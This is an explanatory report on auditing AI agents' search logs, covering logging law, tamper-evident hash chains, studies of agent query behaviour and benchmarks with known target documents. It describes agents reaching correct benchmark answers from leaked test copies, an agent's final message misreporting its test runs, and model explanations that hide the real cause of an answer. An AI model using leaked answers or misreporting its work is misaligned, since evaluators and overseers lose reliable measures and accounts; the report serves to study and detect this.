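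Kim and colleagues demonstrated LEDGER on two sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one, the agent cleaned a table of hourly air-quality readings and described the daily pattern of the main pollutants. Its first script failed because optional software was missing. The graph linked the failure to the repairs, the successful rerun and the final plot. In the other, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for graphs. Its final message reported one passing test run, but the trace showed two. The first tested the main behaviour, and the second tested the agent's later fix for missing nodes.

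These examples show that the links can be useful to a reviewer, but not how often the links are right or whether reviewers find more errors with them than with a plain transcript. Neither session was a search through a document collection. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the tracer's choices can be "incomplete, unstable, or wrong". In the lucky run, the tracer might well draw a "supports" link from the template's clause to each of the 28 unread contracts. A reviewer would have to open the record behind such a link to see that it contained no contract.

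### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, with a level of traceability that suits their purpose (European Commission, *Article 12*). The recorded events must help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the systems after they reach the market, and monitor their operation (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*). The appliedAI Institute points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record for these purposes.

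Article 12 lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft guidance, gives these fields as the times of use, the reference database, the input data that led to a search, and the people involved in oversight. The guidance wrongly presents them as minimum requirements for logging in general. Of the Act's requirements, these fields come closest to a retrieval record because they identify what the system searched and with what input, but they omit the ranked results and the candidates that the system rejected.

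Article 19, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to products under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly.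 An agent that searches a company's own supplier contracts is probably outside Annex III, but it would probably be covered if the company used it to search job applicants' files and pick candidates.

Legislators postponed the duties partly because technical standards were late. Two of those standards concern logging. ISO/IEC 24970 describes common capabilities and an information model for logging events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. The draft European standard prEN 18229-1, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to national members for comment in May 2026. In June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that neither standard was finished. In January, iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gave June 2027 as the planned European publication date.

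Neither the Act nor the stated scope of either standard requires a record of the retrieval path. VDE, a German technology association, lists "risk management activities to identify the appropriate events" among the topics of the European draft, and the international standard is also meant to be used with a risk management system. A provider may therefore have to log the ranked lists and the items the agent opened only if its own risk assessment identifies a bad search as a danger. If the agent selects job applicants, the provider probably could not trace a wrongful rejection without these records. A private agreement can be more explicit, like the demand for audit trails in *James v. Cerebras*.

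*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even a log of every tool call may not satisfy Article 12. It focuses on work that people and AI systems share, where failures often come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody exercised. In the contract example, the log would also have to show whether a lawyer reviewed the agent's deviations or only had the right to review them.

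### Changing pages and missing reasons

The contract archive is an easy case because the company owns it. On the open web, a page can change or disappear an hour after the agent reads it, so the address in the log may lead to different text or to none. The company would have to store the text that the agent received, as well as the search results, including excerpts from pages the agent never opened. It should hash the text it stores from a page rather than the whole page, because a new advertisement would change the page's hash even if the article stayed the same.

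A provider may hide its model's reasoning or return only a summary, and Wang notes that OpenTelemetry's conventions can't expose what the provider withholds. The conventions do include a count of reasoning tokens, so a log might show that the model generated 3,000 tokens of reasoning before turn 9 without including any of the text. Wang and colleagues describe one tool, Watson, that tries to fill such gaps by reconstructing candidate reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. An auditor should keep these reconstructions separate from the log because the agent didn't write them.

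A model's reasoning, where available, may still be wrong about why the model acted. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the examples in multiple-choice prompts so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models tended to follow the pattern, then gave other reasons for their answers without mentioning it. Those were early models, but the problem doesn't depend on their age, because nothing forces an explanation to match the process that produced the action. The entry for turn 9 might read "4417 uses 'forthwith', so other contracts may too". An auditor can confirm from the log that 4417 uses the word and that the agent had read it, so the step had a basis, but would have to rerun the search without contract 4417 to test whether the agent would have searched for "forthwith" anyway.

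### Altered logs

A company that wanted its lucky run to look careful could add false openings to the log afterwards. A hash chain makes such edits easier to detect. The software computes a code for each entry from the entry itself and the code before it:

h_t = H(h_{t−1} ‖ e_t)

where e_t is the entry at turn t, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of text. If someone later inserts an opening at turn 40, the code for turn 40 changes, and so does every code after it.

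This helps only if somebody else holds a code from the original chain. A person who controls the entire log can insert the opening and recompute all the later codes in seconds, and the resulting chain will be consistent. The company should therefore send the final code and the number of entries to an outsider, such as its auditor or a timestamping service, as soon as the run ends. The number matters because anyone can cut the last 20 entries off a chain and leave a valid shorter one.

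Even with an outside copy, the chain proves only that the log has not changed since the copy was made. If the software wrote a false entry at turn 40, the chain preserves it. The chain also can't reveal a run that the company never logged, which matters under a policy that counts the first completed run. If the company registered each run with the outsider before starting it, the outsider could tell when a registered run was missing from the log. The archive's list of files served could expose an unregistered run, as long as different people control the archive and the agent.

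### Private data and retention

The fields most important to an audit often hold private data. OpenTelemetry attaches warnings about sensitive information to query text, message content and tool results, and this sensitivity is a good reason for making these fields optional. Supplier contracts can contain prices, bank details and employees' names. A full log of the careful run would copy parts of at least 85 contracts into a system that may be open to more people than the archive is.

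Removing the content from logs protects the suppliers but weakens the audit. Wang describes a setting in TrueFoundry's products that strips inputs and outputs from exported records and keeps token counts, response times and model details. The remaining data can help find a slow tool, but an auditor could not reconstruct a retrieval path from it.

A better compromise for the contracts is to keep only identifiers, versions, scores and hashes in the log and leave the texts in the archive under their existing access rules. An auditor with permission can then look up each text, provided the archive preserves old versions for as long as the log exists. The excerpts shown to the model need the same treatment, since they are copies of contract text.

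Storing the texts separately also lets the company delete them. If a hash chain covers the texts directly, erasing one employee's name breaks the chain from that entry onwards. When the chain covers only the hashes, the company can erase a text and still verify the chain, although nobody can read that part of the path any more. A hash of a short text, such as a name, gives little protection because anyone can hash a list of likely names and look for a match. Adding a secret random value to the text before hashing prevents this, and the company can destroy the value when it erases the text.

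The Act's minimum of six months may be far too short for a search like this one. If the company ends a contract based on the agent's list, the supplier could sue a year or more later, and the lawyers would want to know whether the agent had read the side letter. But data protection law generally requires a company to delete personal data that it no longer needs. The company could keep the identifiers and hashes for as long as a claim is possible and delete the excerpts and notes sooner, but it would lose the evidence for why the agent didn't open contract 7105.

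## What the logs of working agents show

An auditor can follow a contract search from its log, but can't judge from that log alone whether the search was unusual. If the agent sent almost the same query four times, that could be a fault in the run or something most agents do. Researchers have begun to publish findings from thousands or millions of runs, which auditors can use for comparison. Researchers reading such logs have also found correct answers that came from sources the agent was not supposed to use.

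### Fourteen million search requests

Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, analysed 14.44 million requests that agents sent between June and December 2025 to DeepResearchGym, an open-source service that lets other people's agents search two fixed snapshots of the web. Each log entry holds the query, the time, the sender's IP address, the snapshot searched, the number of documents requested and a setting for how thoroughly to search. The entries don't show which requests belong to the same run.

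Ning and colleagues therefore had to reconstruct the runs. Analysts usually separate people's searches by long gaps in time, but this works badly for agents, which can send many queries at once. The researchers paired about 200,000 queries with the nearest query in time from the same address and used a language model, GPT-5 nano, to judge whether each pair belonged to one research task. A small classifier trained on these judgements reached 94% accuracy on pairs held back from training. They then used the classifier to compare every query in the log with the latest query of each open session from the same address. A query joined the best-matching session if the score was at least 0.5 and no more than ten minutes had passed. Otherwise it started a new session.

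This produced 3.97 million sessions, each an estimate of one run. The researchers read 100 of them, set aside four unusually long ones, and found that each of the others had a single objective. This check would catch two tasks merged into one session, but not one task split into two. All the requests came from 558 addresses, an average of nearly 26,000 requests per address, so a few heavy users could skew the totals. Fewer than 0.4% of a million sampled queries closely resembled questions from four common benchmarks, which suggests that the traffic was not mostly benchmark testing, though the comparison could miss agents that split benchmark questions into parts.

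GPT-5 nano also labelled a sample of the sessions with two to ten queries. It classified 89% as fact-seeking, 7% as reasoning and 4% as how-to questions, and sorted each change of query into one of four kinds. The last column of the table gives the share of all documents in either result list that appear in both.

| Change | Example from the logs | Share of steps | Overlap in results |
|---|---|---|---|
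| Specialisation | "Recent climate data Durban", then "Average temperature in Durban 2025" | 22% | 23% |
| Generalisation | "Key events that ended Hitler's dictatorship", then "Hitler's dictatorship" | 9% | 23% |
| Exploration | "Headquarters of Oberoi Hotels", then "Parent company of Oberoi Hotels" | 37% | 7% |
| Repetition | "Handi-Snacks parent company", then "Who owns Handi-Snacks" | 32% | 78% |

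A second model gave the same label for 95% of 2,000 pairs. The labels are therefore consistent, although two models can share a mistake.

Nearly half of the sessions had only one query, and 90% of the rest had ten or fewer. Deep research products reportedly run 20 or more searches per question. The sessions may be shorter because the clients differ or because the method split some long runs into separate sessions.

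Repetition was more common in fact-seeking sessions (34% of steps) than in reasoning sessions (18%), and in fact-seeking sessions it rose to 43% by the ninth step. Ning and colleagues suggest that repetition may indicate a stalled search, but add that the agent may instead be checking its evidence. An auditor should therefore interpret repetition carefully. For example, the contract policy requires six wordings of one clause, and a labeller would probably class the move from "terminate immediately" to "terminate forthwith" as repetition, so the careful run could look more stuck on this measure than the lucky one.

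The number of documents requested was 1, 5 or 10 in 92% of sessions, although the service allows up to 100, and it changed between steps in only 1.35% of sessions. Many developers have probably fixed the number in their software. In those cases, an auditor who wants to know why an agent saw only ten contracts should ask the developer, because the agent's reasoning will not contain the answer.

### Where new query words come from

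Ning and colleagues also asked whether agents build their queries from what earlier searches returned. Their measure, the Context-driven Term Adoption Rate (CTAR), is the share of new words in a query that appear in earlier results:

CTAR_k = |N_{k+1} ∩ C_k| / |N_{k+1}|

Here N_{k+1} is the set of words in query k+1 that were not in query k, excluding common words such as "the". C_k is the set of words in the documents returned at step k or, in the aggregated version, at any step up to k. The log doesn't store the documents, so the researchers recovered them by rerunning the logged queries against the fixed snapshots.

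Suppose the contract agent searches for "terminate forthwith" and then for "terminate convenience logistics template". The second query has three new words. If the latest results contain "logistics", an earlier result contains "template", and no result contains "convenience", CTAR is 1/3 counting only the latest results and 2/3 counting all results so far. Lawyers use the phrase "termination for convenience", so that word could have come from the model's training.

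The average CTAR per step was 54% when measured against all earlier results and 49% against only the latest ones. A step that adds no new words, such as a query that only reorders the previous one, scores 0 and lowers the average, even though it has no new words to trace. Repetition steps averaged 21%, compared with 78% for specialisation, 70% for exploration and 53% for generalisation. Without the repetition steps, the 54% average would be about 70%.

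Even a high score would not prove that the agent used the documents. A new word may come from the user's question, which the service's log does not contain. For instance, the agent might add "notice" to its second query only because the company asked about termination without notice. CTAR would still credit the search results, because almost every contract contains the word. Matches also become more likely as the results get longer, whether or not the agent reads them. The aggregated score can never be lower than the last-step score, because it adds documents and removes none. The rise from 49 to 54% is therefore weak evidence that agents remember older results. CTAR can also miss real influence, such as when an agent reads "forthwith" and then searches for "immediately".

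*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' queries with the user's words as well as with search results. Its data are 171,264 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, donated by 613 people, including the prompts, queries, search results and answers. In the first round of queries, about 80% of the terms matched the conversation history and 30% matched the latest prompt (a term could match both). Later queries drew more on earlier search results. The share of terms with no visible source was small but grew over the rounds. Amani and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate words taken from search results from words that came from the model's training.

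DeepResearchGym's logs also omit the model, its prompt, its memory, and which of the retrieved documents the developer's software showed it.

The missing model and prompt matter because both affect how an agent searches. Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, searched in response to 634 prompts, but this fell to 478 when the researchers gave it the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat. An average over an unknown mix of models and prompts may therefore not describe any particular agent well.

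Search companies have long used clicks to infer which results people found useful, but an agent can read a result without clicking on it. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) reports on production logs from the AI assistant in Adobe Express, a design product. Because the logs did not record which item the assistant used, every measure of engagement depended on timing.

### Agents' queries and people's

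Researchers who run the agents themselves can record more. For *A Picture of Agentic Search*, Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) gave about 205,000 questions from three public collections to two open-source agents, Search-R1 and AutoRefine. These agents mark the start and end of each query in the text they generate, and the researchers' software used the marks to copy each query during generation. It also recorded the identifiers of the documents the search engine returned, before their text reached the model. The dataset therefore includes runs that broke off before an answer. Each query gave the agent at most three documents. An auditor can tell which documents the agent was shown, but not which of them affected its next step.

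About 5% of the agents' queries contained spelling mistakes, compared with 16% of the people's queries they started from, and question words such as "what" and "why" were 25 to 50% less common. Agents also repeated queries word for word less often than people did, at a rate of 5% compared with 12% on a set of open-ended research questions. This is compatible with the 32% repetition rate in the DeepResearchGym logs, because that figure includes paraphrases. Queries that came from the same question shared 35 to 83% of their words, depending on the collection.

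Pezzuti and colleagues also compared how people and agents revise a query, using figures for people from a 2006 study of search logs. People often asked for more results from the same query or moved on to a new subject, while agents more often rewrote the query or went back to one from several steps earlier. If the collection is fixed, repeating an old query helps only if the earlier results are no longer in the agent's context. Adding a better ranking method to the search engine barely changed how agents revised their queries.

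Model size made more difference. On one collection of 7,405 questions, a version of Search-R1 with 7 billion parameters sent about 21,700 searches, while a version with 3 billion sent 284. Both models are small by current standards, so commercial agents may behave quite differently.

### Improper sources behind correct answers

A log can also show that an agent got a right answer in the wrong way. The clearest cases come from tests, where an agent with web access may find a copy of the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI named this problem search-time contamination in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). They logged every source that three Perplexity agents retrieved and checked those sources for copies of the tests on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. They found copies for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions written by experts,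 and about 1% of those in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents scored higher on the affected questions than on the rest. Those questions might have been easier, so the researchers reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Across the tests, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. The rerun also revealed an effect that comparing the two groups of questions had missed. On a third test, GPQA, the agents had done no better on the affected questions than on the rest, but blocking the site lowered the score of one agent, Sonar Deep Research.

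Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a similar problem on BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions. In March 2026, an improved check flagged 11 questions (0.87%) that a team of agents had solved using leaked benchmark material. For the best single-agent setup, it flagged three (0.24%). The comparison does not establish that teams are more prone to this, because the three are only the cases that an earlier check had missed.

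Anthropic then blocked the leaks and reran the team's 11 problems. Eight of the answers were still correct, and the team's score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In those eight cases the agents could reach the right answer without the leaks, so no one could have told from the rerun score alone that the first path was improper. With another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic also flagged 11 team answers, but only five were still correct after the rerun.

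Transcript reviews probably miss some cases. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic had a model review every transcript and people check the ones it flagged. A later version of the process found three cases that this review had missed. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, reported in late 2025 that its transcript reviews had found agents taking answers from solutions published online.

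An agent's log can contain an improper source that did not help the agent. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent whose full traces they could read, on six medical tests. They distinguished three degrees of leakage: a suspicious address in the search results, a page with the question or its context, and a page with both the question and the answer. On two of the tests, the agent was less accurate on questions where a suspicious address appeared than on the others. Pages with the answer had a much clearer effect. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, the agent's current answer was correct in 8% of cases before such a page appeared and in 90% one turn later.

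Commercial agents hide most of their search path, so for these agents Wang and colleagues relied on the list of pages visited. For 60 of 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research had visited a page that contained both the question and the answer. Gemini scored 97% without web search and 99% with it, so it could probably have answered most of those 60 questions without the page. The visits still make the test a poor measure of research ability, because it is unclear what the agent would have done with ordinary sources.

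### Common habits and justified paths

The company could use its own logs in both ways. If its agent usually opens about 80 contracts and one run opens two, somebody should read that run's log. Reading logs may also turn up something that no rule was written to catch. Suppose a lawyer once saved a list of no-notice contracts in the archive, and the agent copied it. The answer might be correct, but the record of opened files would show that the agent had opened the list and may have relied on a colleague's work of unknown age instead of reading the contracts.

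Explaining why an agent has a habit is harder than finding the habit in its logs. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) examines 600 runs of a production deep-research agent on public questions. In the median run, searches returned 126.5 different web addresses and the agent pursued eight. In runs where searches returned twice as many addresses, the agent pursued about 50% more. Longer lists may lead an agent to open more pages, or a hard question may lead it both to search more and to open more. Counts alone cannot distinguish these explanations or show which documents mattered. In deletion experiments by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, removing the typical document changed neither the answer nor the next query.

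Most DeepResearchGym clients kept to a fixed number of documents, but that does not show that ten is enough for a contract search. The logs do not record whether the answers were right, so they do not show whether the usual number worked. The company's own history has the same limitation. If its agent ignored side letters in every search, a run that ignored them again would look normal.

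## Tests in which the right document is known

A log of a live search can't show which qualifying contracts the agent missed, because nobody has a list of them. Testers therefore use a collection in which they already know the right documents. They plant these documents or have people label them, hide the labels from the agent during the run, and compare the labels with the log afterwards.

The company could do this with a copy of its archive. Its lawyers might write 20 contracts that allow termination without notice, add them to the 12,000, and run the agent. A program can then search the log for each planted contract's number to see whether the contract appeared in a result list, and whether the agent opened it and reported it. If 12 of the 20 never appeared, the problem is in the queries or the search engine. If all 20 appeared but the agent opened only five, better queries would not help.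 Nobody has to judge the agent's reasoning, because the program only compares contract numbers.

### Decision-checkpoint auditing

Li and Zhao applied this design to scientific search and named it decision-checkpoint auditing. They used 540 questions from the AutoResearchBench benchmark, each describing one research paper for the agent to identify. The agent could search the titles and abstracts of 3.16 million papers and the full text of 7,703. It inspected a paper by querying its text, which returned up to three short passages.

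At every turn, the software saved a checkpoint:

c_t = (s_t, a_t, o_t, cost_t)

Here s_t summarises the run so far, including the candidate papers, the earlier queries, the papers the agent has tried to inspect and the excerpts it has kept. The action is a_t, the results are o_t, and cost_t covers tokens and time. Neither the checkpoints nor the messages to the model identify the target. After the run, a program searches the results and inspections for the target's identifier, and a language model checks whether the agent's answer names the right paper.

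The scheme sorts wrong answers by how far the agent got. It may have inspected the target, seen it in a result list without inspecting it, or done neither. Li and Zhao compared five search policies on the same questions:

- *Raw* search told the agent to send the complete question as every query.
- *Keyword* search told it to write short, distinctive queries.
- *Decomposition* split the question into parts and searched once for each.
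- *Adaptive* search reformulated queries until the evidence and candidates settled.
- *Read-first* added a rule about inspection to keyword search.

| Policy | Correct | Wrong, target never seen | Wrong, target seen but not inspected | Wrong, target inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 96 (17.8%) | 333 | 67 | 44 |
| Keyword | 133 (24.6%) | 64 | 277 | 66 |
| Decomposition | 138 (25.6%) | 67 | 277 | 58 |
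| Adaptive | 122 (22.6%) | 68 | 282 | 68 |
| Read-first | 133 (24.6%) | 62 | 273 | 71 |

The read-first row adds up to 539 because a technical error left one run without a record.

Keyword search was modestly more accurate than raw search, but the other columns show a much larger change. Keyword search nearly always brought the target into view, but the agent usually failed to inspect it. Of the 333 questions on which the raw agent never saw the target, the keyword agent answered 64 correctly and saw but did not inspect the target on 182. It also got 36 questions wrong that the raw agent had answered correctly, because it saw the target but did not inspect it.

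Low rank only partly explains why agents failed to inspect target documents that appeared in their results. In the keyword runs, the target first appeared among the top five results on 175 questions, and on 83 of these (47.4%) the agent never inspected it. The share rose to 79% when the target first appeared below rank 50. After seeing the target, the agents had a median of 13 further actions. But 167 of the 277 runs in the "seen but not inspected" category ended at a limit on tokens or turns, so the agent may have been stopped before it could inspect the target.

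These categories show where a failure occurred, but not whether the agent was wrong. An abstract may omit the detail that the question depends on, and an excerpt from a contract may end too early. Someone would have to read the trace to decide whether the agent had a good reason to pass over the paper. A tool called SearchAuditor attempts this kind of diagnosis.

### The read-first rule

One remedy is to make the agent inspect more papers. Under the read-first policy, the agent had to inspect a paper after each search if the latest results contained one it had not yet tried to inspect. The prompt also included this instruction. If the agent tried to search again or answer instead, the software substituted an inspection of the highest-ranked untried paper. An inspection the agent chose itself satisfied the rule, whatever the paper's rank.

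The agent made 27.4% more inspection calls than it did under keyword search. It inspected the target on 199 questions instead of 191, but its accuracy was identical.

Only 22 of the 1,720 forced calls reached the target, or about 1%. Of the 3,478 calls that the agent chose itself, 381 did, or 11%, although that count includes repeated calls to the same paper. The agent was poor at choosing what to inspect, but its choices were better than the search engine's ranking.

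Both policies answered 133 questions correctly, but only 73 of these were the same questions, so read-first gained 60 correct answers and lost 60. Whether the agent inspected the target also changed on 123 questions, although the net increase was only nine. If two versions of the company's agent each reported 30 contracts, the company would need to compare the lists contract by contract before concluding that the versions behaved alike.

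The turnover does not show that the rule caused the changes. Li and Zhao ran each policy once per question, and two runs of the keyword policy might also have disagreed on many questions. They also could not verify that the same model served all the runs, because the provider's name "gpt-5.6-luna" does not identify a fixed version. They therefore treat the comparisons between policies as descriptive.

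About half of the 7,703 full-text papers were targets from the wider benchmark, so a target was probably easier to find than it would be in an ordinary archive. The inspection counts include failed attempts, although every run that inspected the target received some text from it. Nobody established that this text was enough to answer the question, so a wrong answer after inspection may reflect a poor excerpt rather than poor reasoning.

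### Scoring evidence, searches and aspects

Questions with a single target document are the simplest case. Three other benchmarks label several documents per question, and each scores a different part of the retrieval path: *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), *RAVine* (Xu, Long and colleagues, 2025), and BRIGHT-Pro, from *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

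| Benchmark | Questions | Collection | Labels | Scored along the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 830 hard questions with short answers | 100,195 web documents | 6.1 evidence documents per question, of which 2.9 contain the answer | Share of the evidence that the searches retrieved |
| RAVine | 84 queries from Bing's logs | 10.96 million web pages | Pages marked relevant to each query | New relevant pages per search, and share of opened pages that are relevant |
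| BRIGHT-Pro | 739 questions from StackExchange sites | 526,319 passages | 7.1 passages per question, grouped into 3.7 aspects | Aspects that the retrieved passages cover |

**BrowseComp-Plus** adds documents to questions from BrowseComp, which supplies answers but not their sources. Chen and colleagues had a model look for web pages that supported each clue in a question. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the pages and marking the text that justified each clue. The collection also contains distracting pages, found by searching for parts of the questions.

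A fixed collection lets testers change one component at a time. With GPT-5 as the agent, Chen and colleagues replaced BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, with a neural retriever that compares meanings. Recall of the evidence rose from 61.7% to 79.0% and accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1%, with slightly fewer searches. GPT-4.1 answered 35.4% of the questions correctly when it had to search with the better retriever and 93.5% when it was given all the labelled documents, so most of its failures came from searching rather than from reading.

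Newer agents score higher. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, recorded the paths of such agents at several levels. Their search tool retrieved up to 1,000 documents per query and let the agent page through excerpts. With GPT-5.5, accuracy was 83.1%. The searches retrieved 94.7% of the evidence documents, the agent previewed 73.6%, and it opened or cited 58.9%. Recall is 36 percentage points higher if a document counts as found when the search retrieves it than if the agent must open or cite it.

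Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, used the labels to separate failures of search from failures to use what the search had found. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were almost equally accurate, at 69.2% and 68.6%. In about three quarters of the runs where Kimi gave a wrong answer, it had retrieved a document containing the right one. Across all failures, including runs that ended without an answer, the share was 52% for Kimi and under half for DeepSeek. Better queries would therefore help DeepSeek more than Kimi, while Kimi would gain more from better checking of evidence. However, about a fifth of Kimi's wrong answers closely resembled the correct text, so some were probably marked wrong by mistake.

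Liu and colleagues also compared agents on the same question, which removes differences in difficulty. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a document containing the answer and others did not. The agents that retrieved one were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. More searching did not guarantee higher accuracy. The most accurate of the six agents, GLM 5.1, made a median of 14 searches, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, made a median of 33.

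Testers can also use the labels to remove the evidence. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that when six models had a working search tool but the labelled evidence was removed, they answered on average 6.2% of the questions in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% when they had no search tool. Fruitless searching apparently led them away from answers they could have given from memory.

**RAVine** scores each search by what it adds. If D_t is the set of pages that search t returns, R the set of relevant pages and D_{<t} everything that earlier searches returned, the gain from search t is

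gain(t) = |(D_t ∩ R) \ D_{<t}| / |R|

Suppose 30 contracts qualify and a search returns nine of them, six of which have already appeared. The other three are new, so the search's gain is 3/30, or 0.1. If the agent sees every result, the gains over a run add up to the run's recall by exposure. A query that returns only pages that have already appeared has a gain of zero, even if it is sensibly worded.

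All the models that Xu and colleagues tested had a recall below 9%. This is weak evidence about current agents, because the models were small ones from 2024 and 2025, and broad queries probably have more relevant pages than a good answer needs. The comparison between models is more useful. Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off averaged 113 turns in one setting but found only 6.3% of the relevant pages. A Llama model had the highest recall, 8.8%, but its reports covered 24% of the expected content, while a Qwen model with a recall of 5.0% covered 43.5%.

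One reason for this mismatch is memory. Xu and colleagues separately analyzed runs that had retrieved no relevant page and found that, for some models, these runs earned more than half of the score for content. In the remaining runs, better searches were more clearly associated with better reports.

**BRIGHT-Pro** uses questions that need several kinds of evidence. Experts divided each question into aspects, rated their importance and found passages for each. A retriever gets less credit for a second passage on an aspect it has already covered. If the company's question covered both the original clause and any later amendment, an agent that retrieved ten clauses and no amendments would have covered only one of the two aspects.

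Zhao and colleagues describe runs that fail in this way. An agent given a two-part question about climate data ran seven different queries, all about the same half. In another run, 12 searches returned 60 results but only 28 different documents, and none covered the two most important aspects. Counting repeated documents would reveal the problem in the second run but could easily miss it in the first.

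BRIGHT-Pro also shows why testers should run the search engine and the agent together. BM25 ranked 12th of 13 retrievers when given only the original questions, but sixth of ten when an agent wrote the queries over three rounds, because the agent supplied concrete keywords. Better coverage again had a limited effect on the answers. The best and worst of those ten retrievers differed by almost 20 points in coverage, but by only about 0.2 points in final answer quality on a five-point scale.

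### When the labels are incomplete

In all these benchmarks, a document without a label counts as irrelevant, even if nobody has read it. An agent can therefore follow a good path to the right fact on an unlabelled page and still be marked as having failed the search.

Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, measured how often this happens. One of their questions was why glucose meters detect glucose but not other sugars. A search returned a document explaining that the meter's enzyme is specific to D-glucose. The benchmark labelled this document irrelevant, even though the document labelled as the answer contained the same passage word for word. A model that used the passage would have answered correctly, but a scheme based on the labels would have rewarded it for declining to answer.

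The researchers took the top five results from four retrievers and asked language models whether each set contained the answer. Among sets with no labelled document, the models found the answer in 28% for the weakest retriever and 72% for the strongest. The absence of a labelled document was therefore a reasonable sign of a failed search when the retriever was poor, but a very bad sign when the retriever was good. One small model, tested on three of the retrievers, also answered 62 to 67% of these supposed failures correctly, compared with 1% without the documents, so the judges had not simply been lenient. On a second benchmark, where people had chosen the labels, the effect was smaller but still clear: the share rose from 23% to about 40%.

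The error therefore grows as search improves, which makes old labels especially risky for comparing a new agent with its predecessor. Much of the error comes from facts that appear in more than one place. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines 46 questions about long documents where the evidence for the answer also appeared on another page. BM25 ranked the labelled page first for 19.6% of the questions, but it ranked a page with equivalent evidence first for 43.5%.

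Checking every document would solve the problem, but this is feasible only in a small collection. *CMASS* (2026), a set of search tests over 553 million web documents, acknowledges that its labels can miss valid evidence and that an exhaustive check is infeasible. Chen and colleagues met the same difficulty when they added more than nine million unlabelled pages to BrowseComp-Plus. Measured recall fell for the neural retrievers, perhaps partly because they were finding useful pages that had no labels. But the agents using them also became less accurate, so at least some of the new pages were distractions.

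Labels can also mark too many passages as relevant. Experts reviewed the passages that BRIGHT-Pro inherited from an older benchmark and discarded those that gave no explicit evidence for the question.

How much this matters depends on the question. In Li and Zhao's test, the target paper is the answer, so another paper with the same facts would be incorrect. The search for qualifying contracts is similar, because the company needs every one of them. Even in these cases, labels of this kind usually miss a document that influenced the search without containing the answer. Testers have to rerun the search to detect that document's effect.

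If the agent reports all 20 of the company's planted contracts and 30 others, the company can't count the 30 as mistakes, because the original archive has no labels. The lawyers can also plant only wordings they think of, so an agent could find every planted contract and still miss the real ones that say "at will".

Kochergin and Konovalov recommend judging what each retrieved set contains instead of looking for labelled documents. This requires the judgement that the design was meant to avoid, and the judge needs testing too. When they paired questions with documents from unrelated conversations, one small model classified the answer as present in 31% of cases, while a larger one never did. For the contracts, lawyers could read every unlabelled contract that the agent reports and add those that qualify to the list. They would have to do this for each version of the agent they compare, or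 the labels would be biased towards the version whose results they had read.

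## Expert and automated reading of search traces

An auditor with a list of known documents can tell that the agent saw contract 7105 and never opened it, but someone has to read the trace to judge whether that was a mistake. Experts have read and labeled several thousand traces in this way, and researchers use the labels to test whether language models can do this instead.

Reading traces by hand is slow. Wang and colleagues report that seven expert annotators each spent over 300 hours marking errors in 2,790 runs. That averages at least 45 minutes of expert time per run, even though language models had already proposed where the errors might be.

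### Labelling every step

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, present SeekBench, a set of 190 traces with over 1,800 steps that experts labelled one at a time. The labels depend on the kind of step:

- For reasoning, the experts record its purpose (drawing a conclusion from results, making a plan, or assessing what is still missing) and whether the retrieved evidence supports it.
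- For a search, they record whether the query is the first one, a refinement, a follow-up or a repeat.
- For the results, they record whether the text is sufficient to answer the query and whether it is clear. Results about two films with the same title would be unclear.

Three experts labelled the traces independently. To measure their agreement, Shao and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that would occur by chance:

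κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

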